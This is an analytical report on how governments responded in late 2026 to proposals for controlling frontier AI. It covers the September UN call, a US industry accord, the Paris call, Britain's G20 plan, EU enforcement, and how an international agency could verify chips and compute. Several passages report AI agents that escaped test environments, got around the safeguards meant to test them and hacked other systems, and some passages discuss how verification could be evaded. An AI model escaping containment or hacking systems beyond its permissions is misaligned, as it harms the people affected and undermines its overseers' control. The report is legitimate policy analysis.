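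However, the call's own preamble suggests that developers have already lost some control, since it describes systems that circumvented the safeguards meant to test them. A strict reader could conclude that Støre's condition was not being met in September 2026, and that the leaders should have asked for a slowdown at once. Others could reply that engineers can repair a failed safeguard, and that control means noticing a fault and correcting it in time, which is roughly how Valtonen had defined it. The signatories did not have to choose between these readings, because nobody had defined what losing control would look like. Until governments define it, they can all support the condition while disagreeing about whether developers meet it.

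Leaving out a slowdown also had diplomatic advantages. The Emirates were building one of the world's largest AI data centres and would have found it hard to sign a call for less training. Stubb was also thinking of Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed. Trump was to host Xi in Washington on 24 September, three days after the launch, and Stubb told Politico that some kind of guardrails would be in both countries' interest. He hoped the call would build momentum and win over more governments. A demand to slow down would have given Trump an easy reason to dismiss the call, though he dismissed it anyway when he spoke to the Assembly the day after the launch. Finland also had its own interest in avoiding such a demand, because Google was planning to invest €13 billion there.

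### Cooperation or conflict

Most of Stubb's UN speech dealt with world order, and only a small part with AI. Suomenmaa's *Presidentti Stubb YK:n yleiskokouksessa ulkopolitiikasta* (2026) took its headline from his main theme, a choice between cooperation and conflict. Stubb told the Assembly that there are 65 ongoing armed conflicts, the most since the Cold War ended. He argued that distrust, disregard for rules and the erosion of institutions undermine cooperation, and that the world is drifting towards an order of deals and zero-sum games.

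He accepts competition between states but opposes competition without rules. Calea Europeană quotes him as saying that states will always compete, and now do so more intensely than a generation ago, but that he worries about how many break the rules. Anews' *Finland warns of spreading conflicts, calls for more cooperation* (2026) quotes him in English as saying that upholding basic rules and institutions is the best way to ensure that "competition does not escalate into conflict". This makes his three options for AI easier to understand, because a country may compete for data centres, as Finland does, while cooperating on the rules under which everyone competes.

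Stubb also said that governments use trade, technology, energy and supply chains as weapons, and look for choke points to pressure others. His description is close to Carney's in Davos. He added that no country can manage alone and that pressure always has drawbacks. The September call is consistent with this, because it contains requests to developers and governments but no threats to withhold anything. This raises the question of why a government that does not need Finland's approval should agree.

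Stubb answers that large countries benefit from cooperation too. "Small countries need it to survive," he said, in translation, and large ones need it to remain large. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is about the long run, in which allies, trade and common institutions have served American power well. A president who thinks the United States must beat China to the decisive technology within a few years may not care much about the long run. Stubb's case would then have to rest on a more immediate concern, such as the risk of cyberattacks by AI agents that neither government controls.

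### Plurilateralism

Stubb uses the term "plurilateralism" for how willing countries can begin without everybody else. In his UN speech, he defined it as forming ad hoc alliances where broad international cooperation is out of reach. He said such alliances must build on the multilateral system and support the UN, not replace it. His example was the "coalition of the willing" that supports Ukraine.

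He had told Finland's ambassadors much the same in Helsinki four weeks earlier. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* (Stubb, 2026), he said that the path to stronger multilateralism may in many areas "run through plurilateralism". He wanted flexible coalitions on issues that matter to Finland and urged the ambassadors not to let convention and bureaucracy constrain them. An appeal that two leaders agree on over dinner and spread by text message fits that advice closely.

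The call also meets his condition, at least formally. A small group speaks first, but its third demand is addressed to all UN members, and any leader may still sign. The comparison with Ukraine is less encouraging, because countries can send Ukraine their own weapons and money without Russia's consent, while the 20 countries that want control of frontier models do not own the models. They can share incident reports and pay for evaluators, which covers most of the second demand, but they need governments or companies outside the coalition to agree to the first and third. Reporter.gr describes the countries pushing hardest for safeguards as mainly consumers of AI, and cites analysts who doubt that a standards body could achieve much without American and Chinese support.

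Støre accepted that progress depends heavily on China and the United States, but said one cannot begin by giving up. He looked to the G7 and the G20, which he called more focused than the UN. He told NTB that if the G7 agreed, the United States would be part of it, and he told Politico that he would welcome action by the G7 and by Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which also includes China.

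Norway belongs to neither group, and Finland takes part only through the EU. If the G7 took over the idea, the two countries that launched it would have little say in what became of it, as would Kenya and Singapore. That might still be worthwhile if the result restrained developers. But a rule that seven rich countries make for everyone would be hard to reconcile with Stubb's condition that such coalitions support the UN.

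### Influence in place of power

A year before the call, Stubb told the General Assembly that foreign policy rests on values, interests and power, and that power is "a luxury of bigger players". Stubb (2025) argued in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland, Alexander Stubb* that a smaller country's power comes from its capacity to cooperate with others. In the August 2026 speech, he said that because Finland's power is limited, it must try to maximise its influence, and that it does so mainly through NATO, the EU and the UN, which he called sources of power in their own right.

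In this view, starting the September call was worthwhile even if it forced nobody to do anything. If Finland alone had asked OpenAI for access to its models, the company could have politely refused. When Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission ask for the same thing, the company at least has to consider its future customers and regulators. Finland contributed the initiative, the contacts and a president keen to use them. The theory is right about how a small state gets attention, but attention is easy to mistake for influence. Influence would mean that a developer or a major power did something it would not otherwise have done. The list of signatories shows only how many leaders agreed with Finland, and most of them probably held the same view already.

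Finland also has an interest in being seen to lead. It is campaigning for a seat on the UN Security Council in 2029–2030 and, according to the presidency's programme, would promote its candidacy during the General Assembly week. The Assembly elects the Council's temporary members, so Finland needs votes from Africa, Asia, the Gulf and Latin America. The call could help the campaign because it puts Stubb's name beside Ruto's and Ramaphosa's and includes a request for scientific capacity in every region. It also gave Finland a chance to demonstrate the reputation Stubb had described in August, as a bridge-builder and a reliable partner.

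The call seems to have been more than election campaigning. Støre was phoning colleagues about AI before the text existed, and Digi.no reports that the news at the time included a warning by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. But the candidacy gives Finland a reason to keep the coalition broad and the language agreeable, which could become a problem if the next step were something that many voters in the Assembly dislike, such as limits on the spread of capable models.

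### An agency or a network

Finland's leaders agree on the call but have described different bodies to carry it out. Stubb told Politico that "our personal preference" was a body within the UN, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Støre also compares AI to nuclear technology, because it provides both electricity and weapons and states responded to it with a treaty and an agency. Valtonen, in her London speech 18 days before the launch, had preferred a network to a large new institution.

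The proposed network could start within months with whoever was willing, but it could only issue warnings. The proposed agency, founded by treaty, could have inspectors and a right to enter if the countries where the developers are based granted it, but negotiating the treaty would probably take years. The network's speed matters more at first if AI develops as fast as Amodei fears, but a network would not be enough if the main danger is a developer that ignores warnings.

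They also differ about where to start. Valtonen would start from Hassabis's proposed American standards body, and Stubb from the members of the UN. But Stubb told Politico that the options had to stay open so that people (he evidently had Trump in mind) would not reject the body merely because it came under the UN.

The call leaves room for both Valtonen's network and Stubb's agency. Its second demand, for common standards, shared incident reports and trusted evaluation, is close to the network. Its third is a version of the agency, softened by the word "explore" and by the reference to existing mechanisms. A government could carry out the second while negotiating the third for as long as necessary. The president and the foreign minister therefore differ mostly on how much to build and how soon, and there is no sign that this caused a quarrel. Valtonen travelled to New York in the delegation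 Stubb led.

Where they differ, Stubb's view carries more weight abroad. Under section 93 of Finland's constitution, the president directs foreign policy in cooperation with the government, so neither can sensibly run a separate policy. The foreign minister is responsible for communicating important positions to other states and international organisations. Stubb gave Finland's national statement to the General Assembly, so his support for cooperation on AI is the country's position, not just his own. His preference for an agency like the IAEA carries less weight because he called it personal and the text that Orpo also signed does not mention it.

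The same section makes the government responsible for preparing decisions made in the EU. Orpo's ministers therefore set Finland's position on the AI Act, the code of practice and any European system for reporting incidents, under parliament's supervision. Finland can affect American developers most directly through these rules. Stubb can ask companies for mandatory testing in a speech in New York, but Orpo's government would decide how Finland votes on an EU law requiring it.

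## September to December 2026: how the major powers and other states responded

Stubb and President Trump both addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and gave nearly opposite advice on AI. Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, presents his refusal alongside two appeals made earlier that day. Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks, and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

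Trump also compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He attributed both to the same political opponents, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. This made the Finnish and Norwegian task harder, because an American official who adopted the call's language would now seem to be siding with those opponents. Trump did accept some role for government, saying the Justice Department would watch AI closely and act against misuse under existing law.

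He spent part of the speech on a new name for AI. He thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so American documents would call it "super intelligence". Researchers already use that word for the kind of AI that some of them want to ban, so American officials who read a proposal to ban superintelligence may be unsure which kind of AI it covers.

### The White House accord

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the same message to the UN Security Council on 23 September. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue on new technologies, but not if it led to global governance of AI. He listed what the United States was doing on its own, including its work with frontier developers to test new models, and clearinghouses where companies coordinate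 fixes for software flaws. He said American legislators would regulate for Americans and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

Taken literally, that advice gives the signatories of the September call considerable freedom to act. A government that made pre-deployment testing compulsory in its own market would be following it. In practice, though, Washington objects to foreign rules that burden American companies. The only demand Kratsios clearly rejected was the call's third, for an international institution. The first two, on testing and on common standards and incident reports, could go ahead without such an institution.

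Six days later, Trump signed an agreement with American companies that partly overlaps with the first demand. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for the companies. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

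The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unprompted.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody repairs what does not.
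- **An outside auditor or evaluator** checks them again.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is better than the September call in one respect. The call asks for testing before deployment, but a control that applies during training might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

But outsiders will learn little from the audits. Reports go to the company's board, and press accounts of the accord mention no access for foreign governments or their safety institutes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but a public regulator sets the standards for those audits and inspects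 the auditors.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly in a government-sponsored forum to set safety standards. The accord does not limit the pace of development or give the companies the permission Amodei had sought to slow down together.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He and the companies also agreed that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would belong to it or what it would do.

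The first dates came in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards they are to check are settled. Still, this voluntary agreement is easier to judge than the September call, which has no deadlines. By February it should be clear whether all six companies have an auditor.

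### China and the Trump–Xi meeting

Xi Jinping came to Washington two days after Trump's speech. Before the talks, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi described China's position differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as saying at the White House that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The September call contains almost the same sentence. Gold (2026) observes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's stance contrasts even with Xi's.

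China also appears more open to the third demand. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, which fits its 2025 plan and is close to what Stubb prefers. China's absence from the signatories is therefore harder to explain than America's. Beijing may not have wanted to join a text written mostly by American allies while it was promoting its own cooperation organisation. Xi's sentence also does not commit China to testing or inspection, and Chinese officials might accept human control as a principle without wanting foreign evaluators inside Chinese companies.

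At the summit, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a session planned for November. Guterres had asked for something similar that week, modelled on the lines of communication that the United States and the Soviet Union kept open during the Cold War. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and that China's one-page statement gave few details. The White House said that Xi had also accepted the term "super intelligence".

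Trump limited the significance of this almost at once. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI to China because the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. ChinaTalk estimated the gap at six or seven months. If the two governments share little technical information, the channel will not help either of them repair a faulty model, but it could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

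The channel is useful to smaller states, although it excludes them. Finland benefits if the major powers do not mistake an accident for an act of war. However, if an AI agent broke into a Finnish hospital's systems, the incident would concern Finland first, and neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to notify the Finnish government. The second demand in the September call, that governments share reports of serious incidents, would cover that case.

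### Why Britain and France stayed out in September

Britain and France did not sign the September call, perhaps because each was pursuing a different plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said during the UN week that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to push for international AI standards. Macron called for AI models independent of the major powers. France's absence was conspicuous enough that Le Monde Informatique mentioned it in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

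Britain and France were each chairing, or about to chair, a group that includes the United States. They would need Trump's agreement in a few months, which gave them a reason not to sign a text he was likely to denounce immediately. Pride may also have contributed, since Britain began the series of AI summits and France had hosted one. These explanations are guesses, but they fit what the two countries did next better than disagreement with the call's aims would.

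France endorsed the call indirectly. The declaration that Macron presented in November lists the call among the efforts that "have laid the groundwork" for cooperation, alongside the G7's work and the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Britain came closer to a direct endorsement at the end of November, when Burnham adopted the call's central principle.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, seven weeks after the launch in New York, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris call, which has three parts, on evaluation, accountability and early warning. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

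The signatories first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of control over models. They will publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository that could hold test methods, benchmarks and stress-test results. This would help a small foreign ministry a good deal, because each company now reports its tests in its own way, but its value depends on who decides which findings are sensitive.

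The section on accountability contains the developers' most demanding commitments. They promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is the clearest advance on the September call, which does not mention stopping a model. But a developer no longer controls an open model once others have downloaded it, so the promise does not cover those copies. Their only response to this problem is to acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing that risk without losing the benefits of open models.

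The wording on independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later repeats "as appropriate", whereas the leaders had asked for mandatory testing in September. The signatories do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. For OpenAI and Anthropic the obvious authority is American, but the US government did not sign and had only a voluntary accord to offer. The promise may therefore mean little for either company until the US government sets a standard, unless the company also treats European regulators as competent.

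Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage in another country, as in the case of the Norwegian hospital that might have to sue in California. Governments also commit to offering confidential channels for company employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

The last part covers warnings. The signatories want rapid alerts, a common way to classify incidents, and timely reports between companies and governments. To achieve this, they agree only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is even more tentative than the September call's wording on a new institution.

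Verification may have been a sensitive word in Paris as well. The introduction lists it among the areas where results are urgent in both the Dutch copy and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian copy has the same sentence without the word, though it may simply follow an earlier draft rather than reflect a Canadian objection. None of the three copies explains how verification would work.

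### Who signed and who only attended

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies:

- the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft
- France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere
- Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia

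Four research and civil society groups supported the text, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and Nicolas Miailhe's AI Safety Connect.

The Dutch government lists nine signatories, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but it probably copied the attendance list by mistake. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), reports the French presidency's list of eight countries besides France whose leaders took part. Those eight and France are the nine on the Dutch list. Al Bayan names the same six signatories as Canada does.

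Japan's government has said that it did not sign. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the meeting online. In her statement, reproduced by the Japanese technology site ASCII, she named loss of control as a new security problem, alongside cyberattacks, but said that there were various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight, and that governments should discuss them further. The next day her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, explained that Japan should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage, as the Egyptian news site El Balad also reports. Takaichi prefers to build on the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in the G7 in 2023, and wants to host an AI summit soon, so Japan, like Britain and France in September, has a forum of its own to protect.

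Britain also appears not to have signed the text. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the British government's account of the meeting, describes Burnham's offer of the AI Security Institute's expertise and his plans for the G20, but does not mention a signature. The text remains open, so any of these countries could still sign.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) shows that Google, Meta and China are also missing from the list of signatories. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, though the president of its Commission had signed the September call.

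Only five of the 20 countries behind that call signed in Paris, and France was the only new country to sign. The 15 that did not sign include Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. Macron had fewer countries but gained promises from two of the most important developers, made in their own names, whereas the September leaders had only addressed demands to developers. Finland signed both texts, and Stubb welcomed the presence of business leaders in Paris, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

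Even so, Trump's accord covers more frontier developers. All five of the leading American developers in Epoch AI's estimates signed it, but only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in Paris. Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington.

### Promises without enforcement

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Libnanews reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. The lack of limits is the more serious fault, because a company could carry out every evaluation in the text, find that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, publish a non-sensitive summary, and still release the model without breaking an explicit promise. If there were a limit, everyone could at least see that the company had crossed it.

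The race models lead to the same criticism. The accord and the Paris call both increase the effort companies put into safety but leave them free to develop as fast as they like. Judging by Gan's model, this removes only part of the danger. Google's and Meta's absence from the Paris call adds to the problem, since every cautious signatory has to compete with them.

There is still a reasonable case for voluntary steps. Companies can take them now, without their government's consent, while a treaty would take years. Trump can keep the United States out of an agreement between states, but he did not stop OpenAI from signing its own agreement with Finland and Norway. Voluntary practice also gives legislators something to copy. If several companies publish evaluations in the same format for a year, a parliament that wants to make this compulsory will know what it costs and which parts are useful.

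Many companies kept the voluntary commitments they had made in Seoul, a better record than sceptics might expect. But those commitments were mostly to write and publish safety policies, which takes little effort. Companies will find it harder to keep a promise made in Paris when doing so would delay a release while a rival is about to launch. No company has yet faced that situation under the Paris call.

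### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November, three weeks after the Paris meeting, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the institute as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. This warning, from officials who test the models, is probably the strongest about pace that any government discussed here has published.

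Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact", but he did not ask for a slowdown. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four guardrails. The first is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and the third is that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth is that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

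That offer may help smaller states sooner than the compact will. Britain has one of the few bodies able to provide the "trusted evaluation" that the September leaders wanted for every region. How much that body could help Kenya or Moldova would still depend on which models American companies let it test.

In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, so either can weaken the text. Much of Burnham's proposal should be acceptable to Washington, because Trump's accord already provides for internal controls and outside evaluators. A duty to report incidents to foreign governments would be harder to agree on. Burnham hosts the leaders' summit in November 2027 but conceded that the world could not wait until then. Amodei estimates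 that badly behaved agents could do enormous damage before the summit.

### Binding powers in Brussels

The European Commission can act against AI companies without anyone else's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

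The largest possible fine for the invented developer with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion, less than the $3 billion it would lose by delaying a release everywhere until evaluators had finished. A fine alone therefore might not change its behaviour. Losing access to European customers would cost it far more, but Europe would suffer too, so the Commission would presumably try almost everything else first.

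The law also may not apply. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, Europe's binding law has the same gap as the September call, and the voluntary texts from Washington and Paris cover more than the law does because they include training.

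An investigation could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents, because the Commission would be pursuing two companies that had disclosed their own and had signed the Paris call. A compulsory reporting duty would reduce this problem, since a company that hid an incident would then risk a penalty.

### Seven governments compared

By early December, none of these seven governments had asked developers to slow down, and they differed most over a new international body. India signed neither the September call nor the Paris call, so its row is based on the declaration it sponsored at its February summit and on its domestic programme.

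| Country | Pace | Binding rules | New international body | National capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | No slowdown now, but development must stay controllable | Applies the EU's AI Act; signed the call for mandatory testing | Yes; the president prefers a UN agency | Public supercomputer, gigafactory bid, American data centres |
| Canada | No request to slow down | No functioning AI law; plans rules on chatbots | Yes; Carney proposes a "technology stability" body | Stake in Cohere, sovereign data centres |
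| France | No request to slow down | Applies the EU's AI Act; led the voluntary Paris call | Did not sign the September call; works through the G7 and its own meetings | Mistral AI; wants to pool computing power with other states |
| Britain | Warns that AI may outrun control, but has not asked for a slowdown | Seeks a G20 compact on four guardrails | Prefers common standards through the G20 | A leading safety institute |
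| United States | Refuses to slow down | Voluntary accord, perhaps law later | Rejects it | Nearly all leading developers and most of the world's compute |
| China | Wants human control, without a stated limit on pace | Supports tiered risk controls in its 2025 plan | Open to UN oversight; promotes its own cooperation organisation | Own chips, leading open models |
| India | Puts access and development first | Sponsored a voluntary declaration | Did not sign the September call | Subsidised processors, Indian-language models, public services |

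## The international body Finland and others propose, and whether it could work

The idea of an international agency for AI predates the September call and came from the industry. In spring 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed something like the IAEA for work on superintelligence, and Guterres soon supported them. Less than a year later, the search for a single institution had faded, partly because AI's problems were too varied, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The summer's incidents with AI agents revived it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call for such an agency by the end of October 2026, up from 22 at the launch.

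Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, would rather update existing UN bodies than create a single agency, because AI raises different problems in different fields and one agency is unlikely to handle them all. This objection matters less for the body proposed in the September call, which would deal only with frontier models. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Some of these functions need much more cooperation than others from the countries where the developers are based.

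### Setting standards

To write a standard for frontier models, the body would first choose the abilities that worry its members, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It would then pick a test for each ability, set a threshold score, and specify what the developer must do if a model crosses it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". Because who acts and how is agreed in advance, nobody has to predict when a model will become dangerous.

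Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others already have rules of this kind, so the body could start by supplying the common benchmark they lack. It would need three things that the safety institutes have in part: specialists who can design tests, enough access to the models to run them, and reports of incidents that the tests failed to predict.

Regulators have mostly judged a model's ability by the computing power used to train it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares two such rules. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a former American order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists.

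A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly, though. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, and the threshold soon covers models that nobody considers exceptional. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

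Even people who want a strict treaty disagree about how much computation to allow for training an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four specify a training limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis prefers benchmarks, which experts would update perhaps every quarter. The experts would eventually keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Benchmarks seem right for deciding what a developer must do, but compute is still useful for deciding which developers to look at.

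None of this requires new technology or a treaty, and a group of countries could begin next year. The weak point is the tests, because a good result shows only that the testers failed to get a model to do something dangerous, and someone with more time might succeed.

### Counting chips

Verification is harder, and rivals will want it before they accept limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same. The checks would also have to withstand determined cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a government might spend billions of dollars to evade them.

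The IAEA is the usual model for such a body. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. The agency tracks the quantities, seals containers, installs cameras and sends inspectors to check the declaration, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. Its Board of Governors receives the results and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could work the same way, with states declaring their chips and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten divide its job into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that declared chips do only permitted work.

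New chips are probably easier to track than uranium, which is mined in many countries. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agency could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Stubb prefers a UN body, but TSMC is based in Taiwan, which is not a UN member. This problem may be solvable, since the IAEA inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under an agreement that includes the United States.

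Existing chips are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Inspectors would also have to find the buildings where the chips are kept, because sales records don't necessarily include an address.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and usually has cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look odd on such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. These figures apply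 only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret data centre with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether this matters depends on the threshold. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month but would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. An agency could therefore enforce the loosest of the proposed limits with satellites and sales records, at least for now. It would have little chance of enforcing the strictest, because 1,000 chips in a building that resembles a supermarket could reach 10²⁴ in a month.

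Low-cost verification methods could improve the body's chances of working. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video tours of data centres in which the auditor directs the camera, and short-notice requests for an owner to send back particular chips. Both would serve American export controls first and could later support an international agreement. They would detect missing chips but would not help recover them.

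### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector who counts processors learns little about how they are used. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium and detect traces of material that should not be there, but processors hold no such record of the models trained on them.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Software that sorts computing jobs by their power and network use has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be better, but it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a project begun now would finish between 2032 and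 2034.

Other researchers are trying to check what chips are doing from the outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws, including when the chip is declared to be serving customers but is actually training a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Both methods are promising, but they would be much harder to use in a hostile government's data centre than in a laboratory. The crude alternative is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, though the chips' owners would also lose all the permitted work.

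Models are harder to control than chips. A trained model is a file that an engineer can copy to another country in hours, and an inspector who seals the original data centre will not notice. The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly eight kilograms, barely changes.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the physical measurements, such as counts of centrifuges, on which its authority rests. Nothing comparable can be counted in an AI model's abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more hopeful. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its present inspections developed over decades. Of the 193 UN member states, 178 now belong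 to the agency. An AI agency could similarly begin with the largest data centres.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different things. An agency could learn to count chips as the IAEA learned to count nuclear material, but to measure what models can do, it would need testers with access to them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that most analyses stress the limits of the nuclear comparison and that several proposals combine parts of different institutions.

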